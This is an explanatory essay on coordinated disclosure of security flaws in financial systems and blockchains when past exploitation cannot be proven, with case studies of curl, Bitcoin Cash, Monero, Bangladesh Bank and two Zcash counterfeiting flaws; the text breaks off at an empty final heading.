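# Disclosing flaws in financial systems when nobody knows whether they have been exploited

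## How flaws are disclosed, and why money makes it harder

A security flaw is an error in software, in a protocol or in the underlying mathematics that someone could use to steal, forge, spy or disrupt. Disclosure means telling the engineers who can repair the flaw, the organisations that depend on the affected system and, eventually, the public. Security researchers distinguish a flaw from its exploitation, which is its use against a live system. Demonstrating a flaw in a test, as a locksmith might by opening a lock on a workbench, does not count as exploitation.

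The people handling a flaw can often find out whether anyone has exploited it, because server logs show the intrusion or customers report missing money. In other cases, the available evidence can't settle the question. In May 2026 the security researcher Taylor Hornby, working with an AI model, found a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that would have let a forger create coins from nothing. *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (Schneier, 2026) reported the repair on 8 June, when nobody could yet say whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. Similar doubts can arise over banks' computer systems and the cryptography that protects banks and blockchains. Whoever finds such a flaw must decide what to tell the holders of the money without knowing whether any of it is already gone.

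### An ordinary flaw, from report to notice

A minor flaw in curl illustrates the usual procedure. curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, and many other programs have it built in. On 14 May 2026 Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research reported a mistake in the way curl looks up saved passwords. If a user named one account and had saved no password for it, curl could use the password for a different account on the same server. Rogers sent the report through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where only a handful of trusted people can see reports to curl.

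Stefan Eissing wrote the fix. On 17 June the developers contacted a private mailing list that gives makers of Linux systems advance warning of flaws, so that they could prepare their own updates. On 24 June the developers released a corrected version of curl and published a notice, curl's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), named after the flaw's number in a worldwide catalogue. They rated the severity low, listed the affected versions and gave a workaround for users who could not upgrade. The process took 41 days from report to notice.

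Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public later on an agreed schedule. The period of agreed silence is called the embargo. Publishing the details before a repair exists would make them available to every attacker and leave users without protection. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), written for volunteers who maintain code in the PHP programming language, shows how easily developers can break an embargo by accident. Developers of open software keep a public record of each change with a short description, and a description such as "fix SQL injection in login handler" is enough to reveal the flaw.

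The PHP Foundation tells maintainers to release the corrected version first and publish the notice minutes or hours later, never days. Attackers can compare the new version with the old one and work out what changed, while users who have seen no notice have no reason to hurry to update. With a silent fix, a correction released without saying that it closes a security flaw, users never get that notice. The PHP Foundation advises against silent fixes, and so does CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cyber defence agency wrote with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts.

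CISA and its partners are also wary of long embargoes, because an attacker may independently find the same flaw in the meantime. An embargo with many members is more likely to leak, since any of them can publish the flaw, on purpose or by mistake.

### Deadlines

Without an end date, an embargo could let a company keep an embarrassing flaw secret for years. The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Under its *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021, a company had 90 days to release a repair, and the team published the details 30 days after the release, to give users time to install it. If a company released its repair on day 47, the team published on day 77. If it released nothing, the team published on day 90, unless the company had asked for a short grace period.

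Project Zero replaced this rule on 13 November 2026. The team now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not a repair exists (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic, an AI company whose models find flaws in other people's software, published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Both organisations said their main reason was that AI now makes a second party more likely to find the same flaw.

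Anthropic gives serious flaws the shorter time limit, but Silvanovich rejects severity as a guide to timing because it affects how much harm an attacker could do, not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. Anthropic and Project Zero both make some allowance for repairs that can't be made quickly. Anthropic will negotiate a longer schedule when the repair requires changing a technical standard or updating critical infrastructure, and Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor chips. These exceptions matter for finance because a weakness in widely used cryptography is usually in a standard, not in one company's product.

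The limit is much shorter once someone is exploiting the flaw. Google and Anthropic both allow seven days. Google's reason is that attackers can break into more devices and accounts each day the flaw stays undisclosed. The seven-day limit applies when there is, in Project Zero's wording, evidence of active exploitation against real users.

### What money changes

The only useful response to reading about the curl flaw is to update curl, but people who read about a flaw in a bank or a cryptocurrency can also withdraw their deposits or sell their coins within minutes by phone. Those who act early get their money out or get a better price, and those who wait may not, so each holder has a reason to act first even if the flaw itself does no harm. If many withdraw or sell at once, partly because each expects the others to, the resulting run can do more damage than the flaw.

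Statements and even hints about a flaw also move a coin's price. Anyone who knows about the flaw early can bet on a fall in the price and then wait for the announcement. Nobody could profit this way from knowing about curl's password mistake a week early, because curl has no share price. A coin's developers, who must write the announcement, often own a good deal of the coin. They have an honest reason to avoid panic and a selfish one to play the problem down, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one shaped a given sentence.

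Money stolen through a flaw can't always be recovered. After the curl flaw, a worried user could change a password. A bank that spots a fraudulent payment in time can often stop or recall it, and otherwise it can refund the customer from its own funds. But on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, the software accepts any transfer with a valid digital signature, and no office exists to reverse a theft. If a flaw ever let strangers work out owners' secret keys, the software could not distinguish an owner from a thief, and owners would have to move their money before thieves did.

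Finally, one engineer with the right password cannot repair a blockchain. To change its rules, developers need the people who run the network to voluntarily install new software at roughly the same time. These people include the operators of nodes, which are computers that store the ledger and check every new transaction against the rules. They also include miners and validators, who add new batches of transactions, or blocks, to the ledger. Miners earn the right to add blocks by spending computing power, and validators by putting up coins as a deposit. A soft fork tightens the rules, so nodes with older software still accept the new blocks; it holds once most of the mining power or deposits enforce it. A hard fork changes the rules in a way that older software rejects, so operators who don't upgrade can end up on a separate ledger with a separate coin.

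In 2016 an attacker took more than 3.5 million coins, then worth about $50 million, from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Most of the Ethereum community adopted a hard fork that undid the theft. A minority kept the old rules, arguing that the program had only done what its code allowed, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic.

Flaws are also harder to keep secret because node operators must agree to install a repair. Blockchain software is open for anyone to read, so attackers can study the repair while operators are still deciding. Developers who explain why the upgrade is urgent also tell the attackers, but without an explanation some operators will put it off.

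Orderly disclosure is still possible. On 25 April 2018 Cory Fields, a Bitcoin developer, reported a critical flaw in Bitcoin Cash, a rival currency that had split from Bitcoin. Fields recounts in *Responsible disclosure in the era of cryptocurrencies* that exploitation could have made the currency unsafe to use at all. Its developers repaired the flaw without incident, and the public learned of it on 7 May, twelve days after the report. Fields had sent the report anonymously because he feared for his safety if something went wrong with a flaw worth so much money, a concern that people who report password mistakes in curl seldom have.

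### A bank and a blockchain compared

Banks and public blockchains both record who owns what, but they differ in almost every way that matters to someone with a flaw to report.

| | Bank | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the software | The bank, or a supplier under contract to it | Developers propose a change; thousands of node operators each decide whether to install it |
| Who can read the code | Staff and suppliers, for the most part | Anyone |
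| Records of past activity | Private logs that staff and supervisors can search | A public ledger, though privacy coins hide amounts and owners |
| Who covers losses | The bank, then a deposit insurer up to a limit (in the United States, $250,000 per depositor at each bank) | Nobody has a duty to |
| Who helps in a run | The central bank can lend to a solvent bank that is short of cash | Nobody has a duty to; holders sell at whatever price buyers offer |
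| Whom to tell | The bank, which often has a duty to inform its regulator | Whoever the finder can identify and trust |

The bank's advantages all come from having an owner. Someone can switch the system off, search the logs and pay the victims. Most small depositors know their deposits are insured, so they have less reason to withdraw their money when they hear bad news. The drawback is that outsiders have to rely on the bank's account of what happened. By contrast, anyone can examine most blockchains, and outsiders have found many of the flaws.

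The difference between banks and cryptocurrencies is one of degree. Some cryptocurrencies have, in effect, an owner. Early in 2020 the organisation behind IOTA shut its network down for several weeks to stop thefts from a faulty wallet program. Exchanges, where most people buy and sell coins, can suspend trading. Banks run a good deal of open software that they did not write, and they rely on the same published cryptographic standards as everyone else. When one of those standards has a flaw, a bank depends on other people to repair it as much as any coin holder does.

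### What the discloser has to decide

Anyone who knows of a flaw, whether a lone researcher, a developer or a central bank, must decide when to disclose it, to whom, in how much detail and in what words. Ordinary disclosure practice offers some guidance on each of these decisions, but they are all harder when money is at stake.

The deadlines above are based on the assumption that the main danger of early disclosure is that attackers learn of the flaw before users can protect themselves. In a financial system, early disclosure may also start a run. The hour of disclosure matters as well as the day, because a bank and its supervisors can use a weekend to prepare, while cryptocurrencies trade every hour of the year.

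OpenAI has published the most explicit recent scheme for deciding whom to tell about a flaw, a five-stage plan that Zorz (2026) summarises in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. It grew out of two months' work on flaws in PHP. The software's maintainers choose who gets early warning by weighing an organisation's role in protecting others, the time it needs to act and its ability to keep a secret. Governments come in at the third stage, before the wider circle of distributors and operators. In finance, maintainers would also have to weigh the risk that someone warned early will sell first. On a blockchain, they may have trouble saying who should be warned. *Liquefaction* (2024) undermined an assumption built into many blockchain applications, that each account has a single owner. Its researchers concluded that complete private disclosure was impossible, because no central contact existed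 and some of the programs at risk could not change. They privately warned the organisations they judged most exposed, and also told companies, such as Oasis and Flashbots, whose platforms could host the kind of wallet the paper describes.

How much to disclose depends partly on who is being told. Under OpenAI's plan, each participant gets only what its job requires, so one firm might receive signs of intrusion to look for and another a working demonstration of the flaw. The PHP Foundation recommends that public notices include enough detail for users to judge whether they are at risk, but not so much that attackers get a ready-made tool. A partial disclosure reveals much less, admitting a flaw but withholding its full severity or nature. This would be odd for a password mistake, but its defenders have a serious case when the flaw could let someone create money. Critics can reply that holders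 are then deciding whether to keep their money in the system without knowing all the facts.

The PHP Foundation asks for notices to have a plain, specific title with "no drama", and warns against vague hints, which send people looking for the flaw. CISA and its partners say a good notice should include an accurate description, the products at risk, the remedy and whether the flaw is known to have been exploited.

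The ordinary procedure does not handle that last item well. Whoever writes a notice can say that attackers are using the flaw, or that an investigation found no sign of it. The second statement is reassuring if the investigators had complete logs, but nearly worthless if exploitation would have left no mark in them. The deadlines have the same weakness. Evidence of exploitation shortens the limit to seven days, and without it the ordinary limit of weeks or months applies, so a flaw whose history nobody can check gets the same schedule as one that nobody has used. This matters little for curl's password mistake. But if someone might have used a flaw to forge large numbers of coins, holders who keep the currency may own something already worth less than its price, while selling may ruin a currency that is sound. How should the timing, audience, detail and wording of a disclosure change when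 exploitation is neither shown nor ruled out?

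## What can be known about past exploitation

"Neither shown nor ruled out" can mean that nobody has looked yet, or that nobody could ever find out. Announcements often blur the difference. What investigators know about a flaw's past falls into one of four states:

- Exploitation confirmed: investigators have found at least one case.
- Searched for and not found: investigators looked with instruments that would probably have revealed exploitation, and found none.
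- Not searched for: evidence may exist, but nobody has examined it.
- Impossible to find: exploitation leaves no record that anyone could examine afterwards. This is an untraceable flaw.

The same flaw may have been exploited in one system and not in another. On 19 February 2017 a researcher working on Monero, a privacy coin, found a flaw that would have let someone create unlimited coins. The flaw was in CryptoNote, a design that Monero shared with several rivals. The next day Monero's developers searched their whole ledger and found that nobody had used it. In May, luigi1111 and Spagni (2017) published that result in *Disclosure of a Major Bug in CryptoNote Based Currencies* and warned people off three coins that were still unprotected, but did not mention whether anyone had searched those coins' ledgers. On one of the three, Bytecoin, someone had already used the flaw to create 693 million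 coins.

Monero's developers could search the ledger for forged coins only because they knew what to look for. To anyone else, forged coins would have looked genuine. So not noticing exploitation is different from searching for it and finding none, and exploitation that seems untraceable may become traceable once somebody understands the flaw.

### How much an empty search proves

If searchers never raise false alarms, how much an empty search should reassure us depends on two probabilities. The prior, p, is the probability before the search that someone exploited the flaw. The other, d, is the probability that the search would reveal exploitation if it had happened.

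A search can come up empty in two ways. Either someone exploited the flaw and the searchers missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or nobody exploited it, which has probability 1 − p. Together these add up to 1 − pd. The probability of exploitation after an empty search is therefore:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If 10,000 flaws each have a 5% prior probability of having been exploited, we would expect 500 exploited flaws. Searchers who detect 95% of cases would find 475 and miss 25. They would find no evidence of exploitation for 9,525 flaws, of which 25, or about 0.26%, were exploited. If searchers can't detect any past exploitation (d = 0), finding nothing leaves the probability at 5%.

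| Prior (p) | After an empty search, d = 0 | d = 50% | d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 1.2% |

A good search that finds nothing also removes most of the disagreement caused by different priors. Suppose one analyst initially puts the probability of past exploitation at 1% and another puts it at 20%. If the search had a 95% chance of detecting exploitation (d = 95%), their estimates end up about one percentage point apart. If d is zero, they remain 19 points apart, and further searching with the same instruments will not bring them closer.

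The estimated probability that a flaw was exploited stays at the prior if nobody has searched for evidence, or if no records exist to search. A discloser can promise a search and give a date for the result if the records exist, but otherwise can only explain how they arrived at the prior.

Repeating a search for past exploitation helps less than it seems to. Two teams that each catch half of all cases would together catch three quarters only if their misses are independent. If both teams read the same incomplete log, both will miss any case it doesn't record.

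### What sets the prior

Past cases can't supply a reliable frequency for p, the probability that a flaw has already been exploited, because the record includes only exploitation that somebody detected and misses any that left no trace. Estimating p therefore requires judgement, but several facts can inform it.

A flaw's age is one clue to whether it has been exploited, since every year gives attackers another chance. If the chance of exploitation is 1% in any one year, it is about 4% over four years. A long time without a known attack doesn't prove that a system is secure. Truebit, a protocol built on Ethereum, launched in April 2021, and its token lost all its value in an attack on 8 January 2026. In its account of the attack, the security company Cantina remarks that people often take longevity as a sign of security. Because nobody could have missed this attack, Truebit's quiet years were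 good evidence that nobody had yet carried it out, but poor evidence that nobody would. If a flaw can be exploited without a trace, quiet years don't even show that nobody has used it.

The skill needed to find the flaw and the number of people who have that skill also matter. When the developers of Zcash announced an earlier counterfeiting flaw, they argued that few people could have found it and that they had seen no unusually large transfers, according to Fortune (2019). The number of people able to exploit a flaw can jump when the secret spreads. The attack on Bytecoin came soon after Monero's developers had privately warned the other CryptoNote projects. The timing does not prove that the warning leaked, but an estimate of the probability of exploitation that was reasonable in March 2017 would have been too low by the end of April.

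A larger payoff attracts more effort. In the four years covered by *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), the eight largest incidents accounted for 50.6% of the money lost, and the twenty largest for 71.4%. A flaw that lets a thief create coins in a currency worth billions would be among the most valuable to find, though the thief would still have to sell the coins without crashing the price.

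Finally, a thief might not have taken a profit that others could see. In February 2017 an attacker exploited a typing error in the code of Zcoin, another privacy coin, and created 403,050 coins, increasing the number in circulation by 37%. People noticed because the attacker made so many coins, but Zcoin's cryptography could have hidden a smaller forgery. A forger who worked slowly would also be harder to catch. Blockstream, a company that works on Bitcoin, a rival of Zcash, has argued that someone using the 2026 Zcash flaw could have withdrawn forged coins over several days within the normal volume of trade.

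The absence of visible profit therefore works like a weak search. If half of all forgers would be greedy enough to give themselves away, d is 50%, and a prior of 5% falls to 2.6%. An analyst who has already lowered p because no suspicious sales appeared cannot also treat the missing sales as an empty search, because that would count the same evidence twice.

### Ledgers, logs, shielded pools and ciphers

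Past exploitation is easiest to detect on a public ledger, where anyone can recheck every past transaction with corrected software. Litecoin's developers did something close to this on 19 March 2026, when they found a flaw in an optional part of the ledger that hides amounts and scanned the chain for signs that it had been exploited. Someone had already used it once, to withdraw 85,034 coins, according to the Litecoin (2026) post-mortem. Although the feature hides amounts, the attacker had left a mismatch in the published data, and the withdrawn amount was public. The coins had not moved since, so miners could still freeze them. If the developers had only fixed the flaw, the attacker would have been free to spend the coins.

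That same month another scan found no invalid transactions. *Security Disclosure* (Wilcox, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) described an error in zcashd, one of the two main programs that Zcash node operators run. From July 2020, zcashd failed to check the proofs attached to transactions in Zcash's oldest shielded pool when it added a new block. A shielded pool is the part of a privacy coin's ledger where cryptographic proofs hide amounts and owners. An invalid transaction would have stayed in the ledger, so anyone can check for one by running the corrected program over the full history. The other program, Zebra, never had the error and had been running on the live network since 2023. An attack after that date would have split the network in two, which people would have noticed.

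Replaying a ledger can reveal past exploitation when the software failed to apply a sound rule. If the rule itself is wrong, the forged history can look the same as the corrected one.

Banks have logs instead of a shared ledger, so a search can find only what those logs cover and record accurately. Suppose a flaw is three years old, the bank keeps only one year of logs, and exploitation was equally likely at any point in those three years. Investigators who catch 95% of the cases in the logs will catch only about 32% overall, so a search that finds nothing lowers a 5% prior probability of exploitation only to about 3.5%.

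An intruder may also rewrite the logs. In early 2016 thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, by sending orders through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Two of the bank's officials told police that staff could not see records of the outgoing requests and that the printer that normally made paper copies was faulty, according to The Star's *Software, printer problems delayed discovery of Bangladesh heist* (2016). Researchers at the defence company BAE Systems later described malware that could delete outgoing requests from the database, alter the logged balances and tamper with the printouts, Fortune reported (2016). Silicon UK's *Bangladesh Bank Attackers ‘Hacked SWIFT Software’* noted that BAE had found the program in an online collection of malware samples and had not examined the bank's own servers, so the malware's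 link to the theft was a well-supported inference.

Investigators who searched only that bank's database might have found nothing and reported it in good faith. Their search had almost no chance of detecting these thieves, although it would have had a high chance of detecting a clumsier intruder. Records held by another bank can help, because thieves who can edit one bank's logs usually can't edit those of the bank that received the money. Comparing the two can reveal a theft that neither set of logs would show alone. If the intruder only read customers' data, however, no receiving bank has a matching entry.

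For a shielded pool, the second record is the turnstile, a public rule that lets no more coins leave the pool than entered it. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* explains that outsiders cannot see counterfeit coins inside a pool, but the network publishes the amount whenever coins cross its boundary. Suppose owners have put 100 genuine coins into a pool, and a forger creates ten more inside it and withdraws them. The public count falls to 90, as it would after an ordinary withdrawal, while the owners still believe they hold 100. Nobody discovers the shortfall until owners try to withdraw more than 90.

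The turnstile therefore catches a forger who tries to withdraw more than the whole pool holds, but misses one who takes a modest share. The first notice about the 2026 flaw in Orchard, then Zcash's main shielded pool, relied on this check. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* reported that no unauthorised creation of value had been found, and cited the turnstile. The check was real, but its d was low for the kind of theft that most worried holders.

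An upgrade in July 2026 gave the developers a better, though slow, way to find out whether anyone had forged coins. It closed Orchard to deposits and internal transfers, so its coins can only leave through the turnstile. The pool held about 3.66 million coins at the time, and about 3.29 million remained on 30 July. If Orchard empties without the turnstile finding an excess, that will be strong evidence that nobody used the flaw. Galaxy Research, which analyses cryptocurrencies for an investment firm, argues that it would be proof, but some owners will have lost their keys and will never withdraw, and forged coins could leave in place of theirs without causing a shortfall. If the turnstile blocked a withdrawal of genuine coins because the pool had run dry, that would confirm that someone had forged some.

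Someone may be able to exploit a weakness in a cipher without leaving any trace in a bank's systems. Suppose the weakness lets an eavesdropper read encrypted messages copied from the bank's traffic. They could have copied the messages anywhere along the route and read them on their own computers, so even perfect logs would be no help, and d is zero. The absence of visible profit is also little evidence that nobody exploited the weakness, because a spy who wants to keep reading has good reason not to act openly on what they learn. Any confirmation would probably come from a person, such as a defector or someone who leaked documents.

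Exploitation may begin even after a weak cipher is repaired, because an eavesdropper who stored last year's messages can still read them next year. Theft using the same weakness could be easier to trace. If a thief forged a payment order, the owner of the account would see money missing and complain. A lack of reported losses may therefore be good evidence against theft but no evidence against spying.

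### "Many experts missed it, so attackers did too"

When nobody can search for evidence of exploitation, estimates of its likelihood depend entirely on the prior, and people often defend a low prior by pointing to expert scrutiny. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) judged exploitation unlikely, partly because the flaw had "evaded years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers". This inference holds only if experts examined the faulty part of the code and would probably have found the flaw there, if any expert who found it would have reported it, and if attackers had no better chance of finding it.

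A system can be under scrutiny for years without experts reading every line each year. The auditing firm zkSecurity had one week to review Orchard, so its auditors concentrated on the areas of highest risk. They warned that an area with no findings could still contain flaws. They put more weight on a separate computer-checked proof that Orchard's transaction rules match Zcash's published design. A list of past audits is therefore of little use unless it states what each one covered.

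Experts can also examine a flaw and misjudge it. The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug behind a $5.7 million* (2026) reported that thieves took $5.7 million from six blockchains in 2026 using a bug that Cosmos Labs, a software developer, had wrongly cleared. According to MANTRA, one of the six, the attacker put money in the wallet used for the attack almost four hours before a security finding was filed, and first probed the system 11 hours and 45 minutes after the filing. MANTRA drew no conclusion from this timing. The attacker may have found the bug independently while the experts were still assessing it, or may have had a funded wallet ready and learned of the bug from the finding.

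The comparison between experts and attackers is harder to defend. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* treats the flaws that auditors report and the flaws that thieves exploit as separate populations, and does not compare them directly. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend a year on it, without the fixed scope and deadline that an auditor has.

If many experts have missed a flaw, attackers are less likely to have found it, but it takes a great deal of scrutiny to bring that probability close to zero, even if attackers are no better than experts. Suppose 60 experts each had a 2% chance of finding a flaw. The chance that all of them missed it is about 30%, so their failure would not be surprising. If ten attackers looked equally hard, each with the same 2% chance, the probability that at least one of them found it is about 18%. If each expert had a 5% chance, all 60 would have missed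 it only about 5% of the time, so their failure does make a chance that high unlikely.

The lack of a public report does not show that nobody found the flaw. Honest experts report what they find, but dishonest ones have reason not to, so the public record looks the same whether a dishonest person found the flaw or nobody did. In most software, thefts would eventually reveal that someone had found it, but they may not if exploiting the flaw leaves no trace.

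AI weakens the argument further, but only for the recent past. Hornby found the Orchard flaw with a model that had been out for one day. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that the work needed to find serious bugs used to be a barrier to entry. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found serious flaws quickly without specialised tools or instructions. The company also warned that attackers could have a short-term advantage if AI developers released such models carelessly. People with much less training may now be able to find a flaw that the best cryptographers missed for years.

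Even a short period of higher risk can have a large effect on the prior. Suppose a flaw was introduced in May 2022 and had a 1% chance of being exploited each year. By the end of May 2026, the chance that it had been exploited would be about 4%. If AI tools raised the risk to 1% a month for the last four months, the total would be about 7.5%, with those four months contributing about as much as all the time before them. These figures are invented, but they show why the date matters. Experts' failure to find the flaw for years is evidence about who could have found it in 2023, when nobody had these tools, even if a model finds it in 2026. For the last few months before a repair, it matters more which models were available and to whom, and how quickly the developers fixed the flaw once they knew about it.

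## Two Zcash flaws that could have been used without trace

Zcash's developers have twice found a flaw that would have let a forger create coins inside a shielded pool. Both times they repaired it before telling the public, and they could not show whether someone else had already used it. They kept the flaw they found in 2018 secret for eleven months. In 2026 two Zcash organisations disclosed the second flaw within a week of its discovery. Their announcements came a day apart, and the price of Zcash halved after the plainer one.

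### A secret among four people

Zcash hides payments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the network confirm that a transaction obeys the rules without learning the amount or who is involved. In the original shielded pool, Sprout, these proofs depended on a public key that six people generated together in October 2016. Anyone who obtained the matching private key could have forged coins, so the team tried to make sure nobody could get it. According to Sophos (2019), they removed the wireless chips from new computers before generating the key and destroyed the machines afterwards.

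The ceremony went well, but on 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, was revising a conference talk when he noticed an error in the academic paper that the proofs relied on. Because of this error, the public transcript of the ceremony included extra values that a skilled cryptographer could have used to forge coins. Hackett (2019) noted in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* that all the Zcash in existence was then worth more than $1 billion.

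Four people knew at first: Gabizon, his fellow cryptographer Sean Bowe, the chief executive Zooko Wilcox, and Wilcox's brother Nathan, the chief technology officer. They believed that an immediate announcement would cause panic and expose other currencies that used the same method. They also decided against an emergency hard fork and hid the repair in Sapling, a large upgrade already planned for the autumn that replaced both the key and the faulty method.

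In the meantime the transcript was still online. The company took it down and said that someone had deleted it by accident. After Sapling, the company rebuilt the file from DVDs that the ceremony's participants had kept and republished it.

The company did more than fix the flaw silently. It removed the transcript, which it had published so that outsiders could check the ceremony, and gave a false reason for doing so. The argument for lying is that an honest explanation would have pointed attackers to the one file they needed. But the company could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and the faulty paper stayed public. Andrew Miller, a board member of the Zcash Foundation, a non-profit that supports the currency, said that Zcash had been lucky and that the risk would have been much higher if the team had distributed the transcript better.

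Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018, 241 days after the discovery. The four told no one else until then, and they started with their own director of security and the vice-president of marketing. On 13 November they alerted two other currencies that used the method, Komodo and Horizen, without giving them full details. The company's chief operating officer and the five scientists behind the original Zcash papers found out after that. The public learned of the flaw on 5 February 2019.

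The company had picked Komodo and Horizen partly because they had the highest market value of the affected currencies after Zcash. Bitcoin Private, a smaller coin worth $18 million, got no warning and was apparently still vulnerable on the day of the announcement. Bowe said the company saw no responsible way to tell Bitcoin Private's developers, and pointed to evidence that someone involved in the project had secretly created coins for themselves. Wilcox said he had wanted most of the money at risk to be safe before he told more people. Bitcoin Private's holders learned of the flaw at the same time as any potential attackers.

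The company said it did not believe anyone had exploited the flaw in Zcash, but conceded that it could not be certain. It argued that few people had the necessary skill, and it had also monitored the public total of the shielded pool and looked for unusual patterns on the ledger. At that time the total could only be monitored, because the network did not enforce the turnstile as a rule until 21 May 2019, according to the timeline in *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (Jayu, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026).

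Much of the criticism was about power. In MIT Technology Review's *A cryptocurrency company’s covert bug fix has confusing legal implications* (2019), the law professor Angela Walch argued that if four people could keep a critical bug secret for months, Zcash was plainly centralised. Centralisation matters legally in the United States, where a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission had suggested in 2018 that a coin might count as a security, and so fall under stricter rules, if its promoters knew important things that buyers did not. Between March and October 2018, four people knew that Zcash could be counterfeited, and people buying it did not.

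### Four days in 2026

Shielded Labs, an independent organisation that supports Zcash, hired Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic released its Opus 4.8 model on 28 May. The next day Hornby used it to examine the rules for proofs in Orchard, which had become the main shielded pool, and found a check that did not enforce its rule, so the network could accept transactions that it should have refused. The flaw had been there since Orchard opened in May 2022. Working with the model, Hornby also built a complete demonstration that produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in its catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-54496*.

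Hornby reported the flaw late that evening to the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers do much of the work on Zcash's software. They confirmed it within hours, and on 30 May they told their chief executive, Josh Swihart, who began organising the response.

| US Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 May, 11:53 pm | Hornby reports the flaw to ZODL |
| 31 May, evening | ZODL starts to contact miners and exchanges privately |
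| 1 June, about 7:30 pm | Miners and exchanges receive new software |
| 1 June, 10 pm | The planned soft fork fails to take effect |
| Night of 1–2 June, about two hours late | The soft fork takes effect with a second patch and freezes Orchard |
| 2 June, about 3 am | The network becomes stable again |
| 3 June, 12:05 am | The hard fork repairs the flaw and reopens Orchard |

ZODL split the repair in two because corrected code would have shown attackers where to look. The soft fork refused every Orchard transaction, which revealed that something was wrong with Orchard but not what. The hard fork then replaced the faulty check. The release notes followed the same plan. In the notes to *Zebra 4.5.3*, which froze the pool, the Zcash Foundation gave the reason only as "a security issue". In *Zebra 5.0.0 (NU6.2)* (2026), which contained the full repair, it acknowledged a critical bug in Orchard.

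Operators of zcashd, the other main program, got blunter instructions. In its release notes, Zcash (2026) called the upgrade time-critical and warned that the upgraded majority would probably reject blocks from miners who did not install it. It also asked operators to keep staff on hand because another release would follow almost immediately.

ZODL could reach the miners so fast partly because it had done so a few weeks earlier. After a researcher reported several lesser flaws on 4 April, the developers sent patches to the largest mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools installed the patches before the public release on 17 April, thirteen days after the report. The developers froze the Orchard pool three days after the Orchard flaw was reported and repaired it on the fourth day. ZODL attributed the failed activation on 1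 June to coordination problems. The miners had received the new software about two and a half hours earlier.

The speed caused problems for ordinary users. For about 24 hours, people with coins in Orchard could not move them, while those with coins on exchanges kept trading. After the hard fork, some wallets and public ledger viewers were still following the old version of the ledger. In the comments under ZODL's account, one user who could not send coins from a wallet asked whether the money was gone forever. Others explained that the wallet only needed an update, and that its developers would normally have had far more notice.

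### "No evidence" and "no way to prove"

ZODL published *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* on 3 June, and the Zcash Foundation published a similar notice that day. According to Live Bitcoin News, the Foundation said that the flaw could have let someone spend the same coins twice within Orchard, but that the turnstile would have prevented any increase in the total supply. Shielded Labs published its own post, by Wilcox and colleagues, on 4 June.

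| | ZODL, 3 June | Shielded Labs, 4 June |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw allowed | Invalid transactions, including double-spending, within Orchard | Unlimited counterfeit coins within Orchard, with no trace |
| Past exploitation | No evidence of any | Unlikely, but nobody can prove it either way |
| Total supply | Intact | Needs a further upgrade before anyone can verify it |
| State of the matter | Resolved | Repaired, with the question about the past still open |

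Both descriptions can be true of the same flaw. Suppose that owners put 4,000,000 genuine coins into a pool and a forger creates another 200,000 inside it. People now believe they own 4,200,000 coins in total. Nobody can see the excess inside the pool, but the turnstile will let only 4,000,000 coins out, so the last 200,000 can't be withdrawn.

The total supply of Zcash is the sum of the public balances of every part of the ledger. Forged coins inside the pool never enter that sum, so it would look correct whether a forger had made 200,000 coins or a billion. ZODL and the Foundation were right that the supply was intact, in the sense that the turnstile had worked, but holders could not tell from this whether anyone had forged coins in Orchard. The absence of evidence was not much help either, because a forger who took out a modest amount would have left none.

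ZODL's claim that "user funds remained safe" is harder to defend, because it would not be true in the example. The turnstile counts coins but cannot distinguish forged ones from genuine ones. If the forger withdrew early, the 200,000 unpaid coins would belong to people who had paid for theirs. A forger could also have spent the coins inside Orchard, leaving honest people holding counterfeits without knowing it. The turnstile protects everyone outside the pool, but any loss falls on those still inside.

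ZODL's account included a technical section from which a cryptographer could have worked out how serious the flaw was, but its summary for other readers did not use the words "counterfeit" or "unlimited". Shielded Labs used both words near the top of its post and told readers not to rely on its view that exploitation was unlikely.

Zooko Wilcox's approach, or at least his circumstances, had changed since 2018. He was one of the four people who kept the earlier flaw secret, and he co-wrote the frank 2026 post. Two of the others, Bowe and Nathan Wilcox, reviewed the post before publication. The company also admitted its uncertainty in 2019, but more than three months after the repair.

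### The price

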